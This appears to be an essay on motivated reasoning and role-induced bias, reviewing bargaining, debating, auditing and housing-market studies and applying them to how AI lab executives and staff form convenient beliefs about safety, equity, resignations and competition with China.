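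Stubbornness could also explain that last result, since stubborn people might both exaggerate their chances and refuse to compromise. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) explains that the researchers therefore changed the order of events in 1995. Half the participants learned their roles before reading the file. The other half read it, guessed the award, and then learned their roles just before negotiating. Of the pairs who knew their roles from the start, 28 percent failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of those who learned them later. The researchers had expected this because they thought it was easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate later.

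If they were right, a belief deserves more trust when the person formed it before having a stake in it. Sutskever made his argument for secrecy in 2016, when OpenAI had no product to protect, so it deserves more trust than a view about advertising that a chief executive forms while planning to sell ads.

The effect of the order is probably smaller than the one measured in 1995. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers. Fewer pairs settled when they knew their roles early, as before, but the difference was much smaller, and a statistical comparison of the two studies put most of the weight on no effect. They nevertheless called the replication successful, partly because the way people weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of knowing their roles. That is generous, because their results support the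 proposed mechanism better than its practical importance.

Listing the weaknesses in one's own case may reduce the bias. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) asked half of a group of 98 business students to do this before guessing the award. The gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses averaged $4,676 in pairs who made the list and $21,783 in pairs who did not. Four percent of the pairs who made the list failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of the others. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 49 pairs. In the researchers' earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves.

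Later results were mixed. Stark and Milyavsky gave the motorcycle case to 468 law students and found that listing weaknesses reduced the bias in their predictions of the award but not in their views of what would be fair. They also cite a study of practicing lawyers in real cases, where the technique did not work at all. The researchers who ran that study suspected that people resist more when they are more invested in the outcome.

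### Students and debaters given a side at random

Taking a side can change a lawyer's opinion even when her own money doesn't depend on the outcome. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) used a classroom exercise in which 391 law students acted out a Supreme Court hearing on insider trading. The students were randomly assigned to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or play the judge. In most classes, they had 15 to 30 minutes to read and 10 minutes to argue. Then they predicted how the real court would rule.

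More than half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than one in five of those who had argued against it. The students playing judges fell in between. Spamann reminded some students that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers, but the reminder had no detectable effect.

Offering money for accuracy does not seem to reduce bias much either. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glockner (2014) had students act for the prosecution or the defense and offered them 100 euros for accurately predicting the ruling. Stark and Milyavsky report that the offer did not reduce the bias. This is a good reason to think the answers in such experiments are sincere, because people who hid a better answer would have been giving up money.

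The most realistic test comes from competitive debating. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The debaters learn their topic and randomly assigned side 15 minutes before they speak, and may not do research. Just before the speeches, the researchers asked them how likely certain factual statements were to be true. When the topic was free movement within the European Union, for example, one statement was about how many people in the UK saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone without border checks. The researchers also asked how likely the debaters' side was to win in the other rooms, where a speaker's own skill would not affect the result.

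Debaters found facts more believable when the facts helped their assigned side, and thought their side had the better case. On both measures the two sides differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is about a fifth of the average effect in comparable laboratory studies. With a difference that size, if you picked one debater from each side at random, the one arguing for the motion would view it more favorably about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The effect was weak on a third measure, how debaters divided money between charities.

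After an hour of hearing the other side, debaters could list more opposing arguments, but the two groups were no closer together. Raising the prize for accurate answers from 5 euros to 50 also had no clear effect. The debaters had thought up more arguments for their own side and had not allowed for this when judging which side was stronger.

It is therefore unclear how much of this bias is motivated. Spamann prefers the neutral term "role-induced bias" because the effect persists after people have given up the role and no longer have a reason to want their side to win. If preparing one side of a case is enough to bias someone, an executive's beliefs could drift even if she has no strong wish to reach a particular conclusion. *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* describes an auditor who persuades a client to keep her firm by arguing that she can help the client succeed. Those arguments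 will still be on her mind when she has to report whether the client is likely to survive. A chief executive who presents to investors in the morning and judges a safety report in the afternoon is in a similar position.

### Belief as an aid to persuasion

William von Hippel and Robert Trivers proposed an evolutionary reason for such biases in *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011). Liars can give themselves away because they are nervous, visibly trying to control themselves, or tired from keeping track of two versions of events. People who believe their own story avoid these problems, and if someone exposes the falsehood, they can expect a milder punishment for an honest mistake. Natural selection may therefore have favored people who deceived themselves to deceive others better. Von Hippel and Trivers used "self-deception" broadly, to cover one-sided searches for evidence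 as well as knowledge that people hide from themselves.

An earlier set of experiments supports the idea that people protect their self-image. In *Self-Serving Bias and Self-Deception*, von Hippel, Shakarchi and Lakin found that people who rated a task as more important when they had succeeded at it were also more inclined to cheat on mathematics problems, but only when they could excuse the cheating as unintentional. This suggests they wanted to keep seeing themselves as honest, but it doesn't show that self-deception makes anyone more persuasive.

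The debating study provides some evidence on that point. Judges gave higher scores to debaters who already leaned toward the side they drew. But people who agree with a position also tend to know more arguments for it, so the higher scores may reflect better preparation rather than sincerity.

Critics have attacked both the concept of self-deception and its supposed benefit. Robert Kurzban, a psychologist, argued that the mind consists of many specialized parts, so one part can hold a useful error without any self-deception. Others pointed out that people in experiments catch lies only about 54 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, which leaves a liar little to gain from believing the lie. Von Hippel and Trivers replied that those experiments mostly involve strangers and trivial lies, and that people detect lies better when they know each other and can ask questions. Those conditions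 fit founders' dealings with investors, recruits and regulators over several years fairly well. But the proposal is only a possible explanation for the bias, and the evidence that the bias exists does not depend on it.

### The Bayesian objection

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) still identified three open questions thirty-five years after Kunda's article. An older dispute dates from the 1970s, when psychologists objected that people might reach flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions more plausible, without their wishes playing any part. Kunda answered with experiments in which people changed their attitudes only if they felt tense and had nothing else to blame the tension on. Prior beliefs alone do not easily explain this result.

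Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand renewed the objection in *Thinking Clearly About Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020). In a typical study, researchers show Democrats and Republicans the same evidence, find that each group is harsher on the evidence it dislikes, and conclude that political loyalty has distorted their reasoning. But the two groups also start with different beliefs about the issue and trust different sources. Anyone who follows Bayes' rule will doubt a report that conflicts with strong earlier beliefs, just as a doctor doubts a thermometer showing 60 degrees Celsius. Edwards and Smith (1996) treated it as widely accepted that people look harder at arguments that conflict with what they already think, which would happen whether or not they wanted to be right.

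Ditto and Lopez's medical test is open to this objection. If 5 percent of people have the deficiency and the test is wrong 10 percent of the time, someone who gets a bad result has a 32 percent chance of having the deficiency, and someone who gets a good result has a chance of less than 1 percent. Even a person with no feelings about her health would therefore have reason to repeat the test after a bad result but not after a good one.

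Trust in a source can fall in the same way. Suppose an executive and an outside critic read a study that finds an AI model dangerous. Before reading it, the executive thought there was a 10 percent chance that the model was dangerous, and the critic thought 60 percent. Both think there is a 50 percent chance that the study's method is sound. A sound method always gets the right answer, and an unsound one is no better than a coin flip.

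| | Executive | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerous, before | 10% | 60% |
| Chance that the model is dangerous, after | 25% | 82% |
| Chance that the method is sound, before | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the method is sound, after | 17% | 55% |

The study will find danger 75 percent of the time if the model is dangerous, either because the method is sound or because a coin flip happens to give the right answer, and 25 percent of the time if the model is safe. The finding therefore triples both people's odds that the model is dangerous. But the executive expected a sound study to find danger only 10 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip, so she concludes that the method was probably bad. To an onlooker, she would seem to be dismissing unwelcome research, though she has followed Bayes' rule exactly.

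The objection has limits. The executive became more worried, and these assumptions could not explain her becoming less worried or not changing her estimate at all. Motivated reasoning could also have produced her starting figure of 10 percent. If she arrived at it last year by reading only encouraging reports, she is now reasoning correctly from a biased belief.

Assigning debaters to sides at random largely removes the problem of prior beliefs. Chance spreads earlier opinions evenly between the two groups, so those opinions cannot explain why debaters on opposite sides end up disagreeing. A perfect Bayesian would also allow for having prepared only one side, which the debaters did not do. These experiments show an error in reasoning, but they don't show whether wanting the conclusion to be true caused it.

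### Thaler's experiment on trust in news

The economist Michael Thaler's experiment in *The Fake News Effect* (2024) removes the effect of prior beliefs in a different way, by putting every participant in the position of someone who starts at exactly 50 percent. In the example of the dangerous model, that person would learn nothing about the study's method from its result, because a sound study and a coin flip would be equally likely to report danger.

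He asked roughly 1,000 Americans factual questions on politically charged subjects such as immigration and crime, racial discrimination, and gun laws. For each question, they gave a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. The message came from either a source whose messages were always true or one whose messages were always false. They estimated the chance that it came from the truthful source, and earned more if they estimated well.

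Participants thought messages that suited their party were about 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that did not. If they had reasoned by Bayes' rule, they would have judged "higher" and "lower" messages equally likely to be true, whatever their politics, because they had told the researcher that the answer was equally likely to be above or below their midpoint. Different starting beliefs cannot produce this gap, because the comparison is with each person's own midpoint.

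The design depends on people reporting their midpoints accurately. If they shaded their guesses toward the other party, perhaps to seem moderate, they would have a legitimate reason to trust messages that favored their own. Even slight shading could produce the whole 9-point gap without any bias, since the gap would appear if people privately saw a 54.5 percent chance that the truth was on their party's side of their guess. The payment for accuracy discourages such shading but doesn't rule it out.

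In a second study, *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, Thaler used the same method on subjects such as cancer survival and infant mortality, where almost everyone hopes for the same answer. He found no tendency to trust good news more than bad, so wanting something to be true was not enough to bias people. The bias appeared when the answer reflected on a group they belonged to. It is therefore more relevant to the staff of a company with a mission than to someone who would merely be pleased to hear that a technology is safe.

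### What carries over to executives

Most relevant to AI labs is the finding that being assigned a side can change what people sincerely believe within an hour, even when they are capable, have read the same material as their opponents and would earn money for being right. An executive can therefore argue for a profitable position in good faith and still hold it partly because of her job.

We can't tell from the experiments whether a particular executive has done this. About 50 of every 100 students who argued for the government in Spamann's exercise predicted that it would win. About 20 of them would have predicted the same if they had argued for the defendant, assuming that the role pushed nobody toward predicting a win for the other side. The other 30 made that prediction only because they had been randomly assigned to the government's side, and neither the students nor their teacher could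 tell who they were. If the effect were as small as the one among debaters, the role would explain far fewer of the predictions.

Executives also choose their roles. Many people joined AI labs because they already believed in scaling, or in the value of building AI carefully before somebody else built it carelessly. Their beliefs would match their employers' interests even if the job had not changed them. Random assignment rules out this explanation in the experiments.

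In the motorcycle experiment a $40,000 settlement was worth $4 in real money, while a founder's shares may be worth billions. Larger stakes give people more reason to want a particular conclusion, but they may also increase the penalty for being wrong, and no experiment has raised both the incentive and the penalty on anything like this scale. The effect probably depends on who suffers from the mistake. A lab that is wrong about how much computing power it needs can go bankrupt, so its leaders have a strong reason to get this right. If they are wrong about whether ads gradually make a chatbot less trustworthy, most of the harm may fall on users, and much later.

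The experiments also lasted minutes or weeks, whereas executives spend years in their jobs. There is little evidence that the bias grows with time, though it seems natural that it would. Students in one of Spamann's classes learned their roles five days ahead, and their predictions were closer together than those of students who had learned them half an hour before. That class also read a longer extract from the case, so the extra time may not explain the difference.

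Most participants were students with no special knowledge of the question, and the evidence on expertise is mixed. More experienced and successful debaters were less biased about facts but just as confident in their assigned side. In a study summarized by Temple Law School, cultural values did not affect how 217 lawyers answered legal questions, but they did affect the answers of 284 law students. The lawyers' protection from bias applied only to decisions that involved legal reasoning. By analogy, an AI researcher's expertise might protect her judgment about a training run but do little for her judgment about military contracts or regulation.

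Experience in real disputes did not seem to help lawyers predict how their own cases would end. Stark and Milyavsky describe a study of about 2,000 California civil trials, in which 61 percent of plaintiffs and 24 percent of defendants had turned down a settlement offer that was better for them than the verdict. The defendants' mistakes cost an average of $1.1 million each. Lawyers with more years in practice did no better. Some of these refusals were no doubt reasonable gambles that failed, and the study left out the many cases that settled, where the lawyers may have judged better.

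Those lawyers at least received verdicts. Babcock and colleagues doubted that verdicts would cure the bias, because a disappointed litigant can blame the judge and would have to lose many times before she accepted that her own judgment was at fault. AI executives get clear feedback on some of their beliefs, such as how well a larger model will perform. But they may never get a result that forces them to reconsider whether it was right to withhold a model or to put ads beside its answers.

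## How an organization's sincere beliefs come to match its interests

An organization can come to hold a convenient belief even if nobody in it reasons badly. Its beliefs depend in practice on who works there and what information reaches its leaders, and its interests affect both.

### Hiring, promotion and exit

Hiring and promotion can shift the beliefs within an organization without anyone lying or changing their mind. Suppose half the qualified researchers in a field think it wise to build more powerful AI models quickly, and the rest think it reckless. If the enthusiasts are three times as likely as the doubters to take a job at a lab building such models, they will make up 75 percent of its staff. Suppose managers then promote one in five enthusiasts but only one in ten doubters, because enthusiasts volunteer for the most important projects. About 86 percent of the people promoted will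 be enthusiasts, even though each manager may have chosen the best candidate.

Roland Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) describes a model by Eric Van den Steen in which managers with a strong vision attract employees who already share it. The company gains because people who agree are easier to coordinate. A lab therefore has good business reasons to hire people who already share its beliefs, whether or not it wants to avoid criticism.

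The shared belief may still be correct, since the enthusiasts may understand the technology better than the doubters. But agreement within the lab is much weaker evidence than it seems. If 86 percent of senior staff support the plan, for example, that mostly reflects whom the company hired and promoted.

Departures have a similar effect. A researcher who thinks the plan is reckless has more reason to leave, and the doubters who remain lose an ally. In the earlier example, 11 of the 40 opponents on a staff of 100 left. If they start a rival company, 40 percent of the two companies' combined staff still oppose the plan. But only about a third of the old company's staff now oppose it, while everyone at the new one does. Employees of both will hear less disagreement than before.

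### Auditors and small concessions

Auditors are the best-studied example of professionals whose income depends on the people they are supposed to judge. US law requires publicly traded companies to have independent accountants check their books, but each company chooses and pays its own auditors. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that few auditors set out to deceive anyone. They used the term "moral seduction" for pressure to slant conclusions that builds up gradually, without most professionals noticing.

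Their example covers four years. In the first year, an auditor lets a client keep an accounting practice that is barely permissible. In the second, the client goes slightly too far, and the auditor overlooks it because objecting would cast doubt on last year's decision. In the third, she approves accounts that clearly break the rules, hoping the client will fix the problem before the next audit. By the fourth, she and the client are both hiding what they did. Her judgment was defensible at first and is a pretext by the end, though she never decided to become dishonest.

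Moore and colleagues hypothesized that this was how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen came to approve the books of Enron, the energy company whose collapse also ruined Andersen. The same pattern may apply to some changes at AI labs, such as OpenAI's gradual use of more data to choose and measure ChatGPT's ads. But a company could have planned every step from the start and introduced them in the same order, so the order alone doesn't show that anyone's standards slipped.

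What a company measures affects which problems its managers notice. A large accounting firm can survive losing one client, but the partner in charge of that client may find it harder to recover, because the firm judges her on her individual accounts. Lawsuits over a bad audit come years later, if at all. Similarly, an executive who runs a chatbot sees user numbers and revenue every week, while any loss of public trust may take years to show. OpenAI published its advertising income several times in 2026, but gave no figures when it said ads had not affected consumer trust.

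Objecting also has more immediate consequences than going along. An auditor who objects disappoints people she works with every day and may lose income immediately, while the investors she protects are strangers who will probably never hear of it. If she goes along, she faces only some chance of disgrace later. Moore and colleagues argued that people choosing between a certain loss and a possible larger one tend to risk the larger one.

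Appointing a dissenter doesn't solve this if managers can ignore her. Andersen had a Professional Standards Group to hold its auditors to the rules, but the firm's top leaders overruled its advice on Enron. OpenAI's council on well-being unanimously opposed adult content in ChatGPT but could not stop work on it. Moore and colleagues wanted legal protection for such groups. Employees who know what the boss wants to hear tend to find reasons for it, but in laboratory research that Moore and colleagues cited, people reasoned more self-critically when they had to answer to experts whom they respected and whose opinions they could not easily guess.

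*Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, a later paper by three of the four researchers, tested whether people who have taken a side can set it aside. In one experiment, 112 volunteers worked in groups of four, as the buyer and seller of a company and an agent for each. The agents advised their clients, then privately gave the experimenter their own valuation of the company. They earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million. On average, sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

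Some agents received a flat fee, some a payment tied to their client's result, and some the chance of future business. These differences had no significant effect on the bias in their private valuations. With only 56 agents, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but even the valuations of agents on a flat fee favored their clients, though these agents gained nothing by it. The agents knew they were biased but greatly underestimated the size of the bias. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million, but their valuations were on average $4.2 million below the professors' valuations.

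The researchers also gave five borderline accounting problems to about 130 working auditors, all recently from Andersen. Andersen's fate had made them cautious, and most rejected the accounts whichever role they were given. But those who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who imagined working for an outside investor.

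These results suggest that a lab could take away its safety researchers' shares and still get judgments that favor the lab. They also limit what an investigator can learn from private messages. In 2000, US regulators looked for an email or memo proving that an auditor had knowingly slanted an audit, and the industry replied that no one had found any tainted cases. Moore and colleagues answered that if the bias is unconscious, such a memo may never have existed. Similarly, Musk's lawyers found no message showing that OpenAI's safety arguments were a pretext, which is evidence against pretext but hardly any evidence against motivated reasoning.

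### How denial spreads

People's colleagues can also affect how much they want to know. Bénabou modeled a group of people working on a shared project who all see the same bad news. Each person can accept the news or explain it away. Explaining it away lets them enjoy hope while they wait for the outcome, but it also keeps them working on a project they should abandon. Nobody in the model has private information, so they have no reason to copy each other because a colleague might know more.

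The following example uses invented numbers and leaves out some details of the model. Ana and Ben are working on a project that pays out in a year. If the project is sound, each person who keeps working will add 50 to each of their payoffs, so each gets 100 if both work. If it is flawed, each person who keeps working will reduce each of their payoffs by 30. Working takes effort worth 5. Looking forward to a result, or dreading it, counts for 30 percent as much as the result itself.

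Both now see evidence that the project is flawed. A person who accepts this stops working, and one who denies it carries on, expecting 100. Neither finds out what the other did until the end. Ana's total depends on what both of them do.

| | Ben accepts the news | Ben denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana accepts the news | 0 | −39 |
| Ana denies it | −5 | −35 |

If Ben accepts the news, Ana is better off accepting it too. Denial would give her hope worth 30, but by carrying on she would lose 5 in effort and another 30 in losses. If Ben denies the news, Ana loses 30 from his work whatever she does. If she accepts the truth, she also loses 9 from dreading that loss for a year. Denial spares her the dread and gives her hope worth 30. Together these are worth 39, slightly more than the additional 35 she would lose by carrying on.

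Ben's denial has made the truth more painful than it would have been if he had accepted the news, so Ana has more reason to avoid it. Each does best by doing what the other does, so they can end up both denying the news or both accepting it, although they would both be much better off accepting it.

The effect reverses when a colleague's optimism is useful. Suppose the work takes effort worth 47, but each person's work brings 20 to both even if the project is flawed. If Ben accepts the bad news, Ana gets 0 by accepting it and 3 by denying it. If he denies it, she gets 26 by accepting it and 23 by denying it. His optimism makes the bad news less bad for her, so his denial makes her less likely to deny it too. If both deny the news, each gets 23, compared with 0 if both accept it. Bénabou calls this kind of shared optimism valuable morale and reserves "groupthink" for the harmful kind.

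In this example Ana doesn't allow for her own tendency to deny bad news, but people in the main version of Bénabou's model do. They therefore trust their hopes less, which makes denial harder to sustain. In that version, shared denial and shared realism are both possible only if colleagues' mistakes do enough damage.

The model also predicts that beliefs will spread mainly from leaders to staff. Workers can lose their jobs if their chief executive is too optimistic, but the chief executive loses little if one worker is. The chief executive's denial therefore makes the truth much more painful for workers than a worker's denial makes it for the chief executive. Under some conditions, the workers' attitude to bad news depends entirely on the leader's.

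Bénabou expected harmful denial to be most common in ventures with complex new technology that usually bring good returns but could end in disaster, especially if the people involved cannot easily leave. AI labs clearly fit the first part, but they fit the second less well because many researchers can find work at another lab. Still, someone who fears that AI will endanger everybody does not escape the danger by changing employers. Bénabou makes a similar point about global warming.

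The model gives organizations a reason to set up protections for dissenters before knowing what they will say. Once bad news has arrived and people have invested in hope, they may all prefer not to hear it, even if they would earlier have voted to be told.

This model describes what could happen, but Bénabou did not test it on a company. He noted in 2013 that no one had yet formally studied motivated beliefs across a whole firm or market, and he relied on case studies such as the official inquiries into the loss of two space shuttles. Such events often have other explanations, including that employees understood the problem but were afraid to mention it.

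### Equity and the bankers' own homes

Equity makes employees depend more on one another's decisions, which in Bénabou's model makes shared denial more likely. Whether employees keep their stock can also reveal what they believe, because people who know that their company is about to fail would normally sell. Enron's employees had on average 58 percent of their pension savings in its stock and could have sold at almost any time, but most never did. At the investment bank Bear Stearns, employees held 30 percent of the stock until the last day and lost their savings and their jobs.

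A popular account of the 2008 financial crisis holds that bankers knew house prices would collapse and went on selling mortgage investments anyway. If so, they should have protected their own money. They kept shares in their own firms, which could mean that they didn't expect a collapse. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) points out that loyalty could also explain this, and looks instead at what people in the mortgage business did with their own homes before the crash.

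The researchers picked 400 mid-level managers in securitization, the business of bundling loans into tradable investments, mostly from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. They used public records to trace the homes each manager bought and sold. For comparison, they did the same for 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialize in real estate. The analysts worked for similar financial firms and also received large bonuses, so comparing them with the managers helps separate the effects of beliefs about housing from those of sudden wealth.

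The managers did not act as if they expected a crash. In 2005, those who already owned a home bought a second one or moved to a more expensive one at a rate of about 12 per 100, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers, though the difference from the lawyers could be due to chance. The managers were no quicker than the other groups to sell during the boom. They sold slightly more in 2007 and 2008, but Cheng and colleagues found signs that this was because many had lost their jobs.

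Between 2000 and 2010, the managers' estimated return on housing and cash combined was about 4.5 percentage points lower than the analysts', after adjusting for age. Managers at firms that issued mortgage investments did worse than those at firms that bought them, though one would expect the reverse if the issuers had foreseen the housing crash.

The study doesn't establish what they thought about their products. They were not subprime borrowers (people with poor credit), so their own home purchases are weak evidence of how they judged subprime loans. Some may have protected themselves in ways that property records don't show, such as by betting against housing stocks. A few may also have seen the crash coming without noticeably changing the average.

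Personal stakes of this kind are good evidence of sincerity but poor evidence of sound reasoning. Suppose a manager who secretly expected a crash had a 2 percent chance of buying another house in 2005, and an optimistic one had a 12 percent chance. A purchase would then make the odds that the manager was sincerely optimistic six times higher. But if an optimist who had studied the market carefully and one who had read only encouraging reports were equally likely to buy, the purchase would not help distinguish updating from motivated reasoning.

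In a preliminary version of their study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) found that real estate lawyers did better with their own homes than the securitization managers did with theirs. The lawyers also knew the property business but did not make their living by bundling mortgages. The lawyers' results suggest that a better reading of the market was possible at the time, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

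Owning shares in an AI lab is weaker evidence of what someone believes about safety than owning a house is of what they believe about house prices. A researcher who keeps her shares is betting that the company will make money, which it could do while making the world more dangerous. A catastrophe would make the shares worthless, but it would do the same to almost everything else she could have bought with the money. She could therefore expect a catastrophe and still see no reason to sell.

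### What departures from AI labs show

Giving up shares is more informative, and some people who left AI labs have done so. Others left for a good job or their own company, which makes it harder to tell how much they sacrificed.

Anthropic's founders belong to the second group. Some of them seem to have left on principle, given the reported disagreement over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's investment. Leaving was risky because the new company had no product, but it gave them control and founders' shares. Their departure removed some of the people most likely to object to OpenAI's plans and gave Anthropic a founding staff who agreed that a safety-minded lab should build advanced AI itself. The company has presented itself as the more responsible lab ever since, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). That belief is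 as convenient for Anthropic as the belief in raising capital was for OpenAI.

More safety staff left OpenAI in 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led its work on controlling future superhuman AI with Sutskever, resigned that May, within hours of Sutskever announcing his own departure. A few days later Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and he soon joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had left in April. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose equity worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. But employees had to decide whether to speak out based on what they expected to lose at the time.

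The most widely read resignation was Jacob Coxon's from Anthropic. On September 8, 2026, Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that both labs were "gambling with our lives". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity would have vested, or become his to keep. He told Mills he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic.

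This is good evidence that he was sincere, for the same reason that the managers' houses were, although the value of the shares he gave up is not public and his post brought him an audience of more than 100 million. It doesn't show that he was right. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried about what pressure to race would lead it to do.

Coxon told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. If he is right, people there may sincerely overestimate their rivals because the fear makes their own work seem necessary. But he was a new employee describing an impression, and people who stayed might call the same concern realistic.

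Believing that AI is dangerous is not especially inconvenient for a lab. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, described how both companies used Coxon's post to draw attention to their own safety work while they needed capital and were preparing to go public. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of human extinction diverts attention from existing harms, such as the military use of AI. It would be more inconvenient for a lab to believe that its own work makes the danger worse. Anyone looking for denial should therefore ask whether employees can say that, and what happens to them if they do.

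Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. A company in shared denial would be unlikely to have a senior safety researcher who says this openly. But his reply doesn't show how much influence he has on what the company builds.

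Financial interest also fails to predict what some people say. Coxon still held OpenAI equity when he criticized the company and called for a pause, so his warning could have cost him money if people had acted on it. Lab employees also pressed for restraint in a public statement in July 2026, and some presumably owned shares. Equity may make such views less common, but it doesn't rule them out. Shareholders can even have a financial reason to want restraint, if they think a serious accident would destroy the company or that a slowdown would hurt competitors more.

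### The data that would be needed

Resignations that make the news are a poor sample because they exclude people who leave quietly and people who have doubts but stay. Mills noted that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first, presumably until their stock vested. If many people wait for their shares to vest before leaving, equity affects when they speak out, but perhaps not what they believe.

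To measure selection, a researcher would need to know what applicants believed before a lab hired or rejected them, and who turned down an offer. For promotions, she would have to compare people with similar records but different views. For exits, she would need to know when each person's shares vested and what they believed well before leaving, since people may explain a departure differently afterward.

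She would also have to ask the same employees the same questions every year. Suppose a lab's staff put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent on average one year and 11 percent the next. The drop could come from good safety research, pressure to be optimistic, or turnover. Say that 80 of the 100 employees stayed, and their average fell from 15 percent to 12. The 20 who left had an average of 40 percent, and the 20 who replaced them had an average of 7 percent. The people who stayed account for 2.4 points of the 9-point drop, and turnover accounts for the other 6.6. An outsider who saw only the two overall averages might overestimate how much individual employees had changed their minds.

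Surveys could also help show whether owning equity changes employees' beliefs. Once a lab's shares trade on a stock market, employees can sell theirs as restrictions lift. If sellers' views of the company's risks then shift relative to those of similar colleagues who cannot yet sell, the stake may have been affecting their judgment. The comparison would work best if a rule decided who could sell first, because people who choose to sell may already have had doubts.

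The survey questions would have to be specific, because "Is AI dangerous?" would reveal little at a lab where nearly everyone agrees that it is. Employees could estimate the chance that a particular safety test will fail by a certain date, or that slowing down would let a named rival take the lead, and researchers could later compare the answers with what happened. The labs already have records of hiring, promotions and exits, but employees might not answer honestly if they thought their managers could see the results, so an outside organization would probably have to run the survey and keep the individual answers.

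## Competition with China as a reason for changing course

Jacob Coxon's complaint about "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic concerned China as well as OpenAI. Since 2024 American labs have cited competition with China, or with authoritarian states in general, as a reason to take on military work, avoid regulation and train on copyrighted material. A serious threat could justify all of this, but citing one would also be convenient for a lab that wanted these things anyway.

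### The argument premise by premise

The full argument for dropping a restriction has five premises:

1. A Chinese rival will build the system whether or not we do.
2. The world would be worse off if the rival took the lead.
3. Our restraint would not slow the rival down.
4. Dropping the restriction would preserve our lead.
5. No less harmful step would preserve it.

This kind of argument depends on all five premises, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33 percent.

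There is good evidence that Chinese companies will keep building advanced AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public interview from 2025, Amodei called DeepSeek the first Chinese company to go "toe to toe" with the leading American labs in engineering. It is less certain how fast these companies can go, because they need chips. Amodei thought Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, was about four years behind the American company Nvidia. But Lisa Su, who runs the American chipmaker AMD, told a Senate hearing that May that China was catching up because developers can get a lot done without the best chips (reproduced in Lima-Strong's *Transcript*, 2025).

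Whether a Chinese lead would be worse depends partly on the danger. If the danger is surveillance or military coercion, it matters a great deal which government has the best systems. If it is AI that acts against human interests on its own, which Amodei said could threaten all of humanity, a system Americans build in a hurry could be as dangerous as a Chinese one. OpenAI also acknowledged in its 2026 principles for national security work that giving powerful AI to "any government" risks concentrating power.

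Nobody knows whether restraint would slow China down, because no leading lab had tried it when companies began making this argument. Amodei supported talks with China but found it hard to imagine either side slowing much, given the technology's economic and military value. He thought strong evidence that AI was about to escape human control might make a narrow agreement possible. The claim that restraint would not slow China is easier to defend for one company than for a country. If one American lab slows down, its American competitors carry on and China has little reason to react, but if they all slow down, Chinese developers have fewer advances to copy and perhaps less reason to hurry.

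How much a restriction shrinks the lead depends on details that lab leaders seldom discuss, such as whether work can continue while the government tests a model. Suppose an American lab is six months ahead of a Chinese one that improves at the same pace, and the government takes two months to test each new model before release. If the lab can train its next model during the tests, every release comes two months late, and the lead drops to four months and stays there. If all work has to stop during the tests, the lab loses another two months with each model, and the lead is gone after three models.

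Less harmful ways to preserve a lead include better protection against theft and limits on chip exports. Amodei estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of AI falls about fourfold each year. If so, a developer with the same methods as its rival but a quarter of the budget would reach the same level a year later, and one with a hundredth of the budget would reach it about 3.3 years later. Effective chip controls could therefore extend a lead by much more than a two-month safety test would shorten it.

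### OpenAI's military work

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) that the company then removed the military ban without announcing it. The revised policy still prohibited using OpenAI's technology to develop or use weapons.

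OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first said that the new policy was meant to be clearer and easier to apply. He later said that OpenAI wanted to pursue certain national security projects, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, also described cybersecurity work with the Pentagon, according to NBC San Diego. Neither explanation relied on competition with China.

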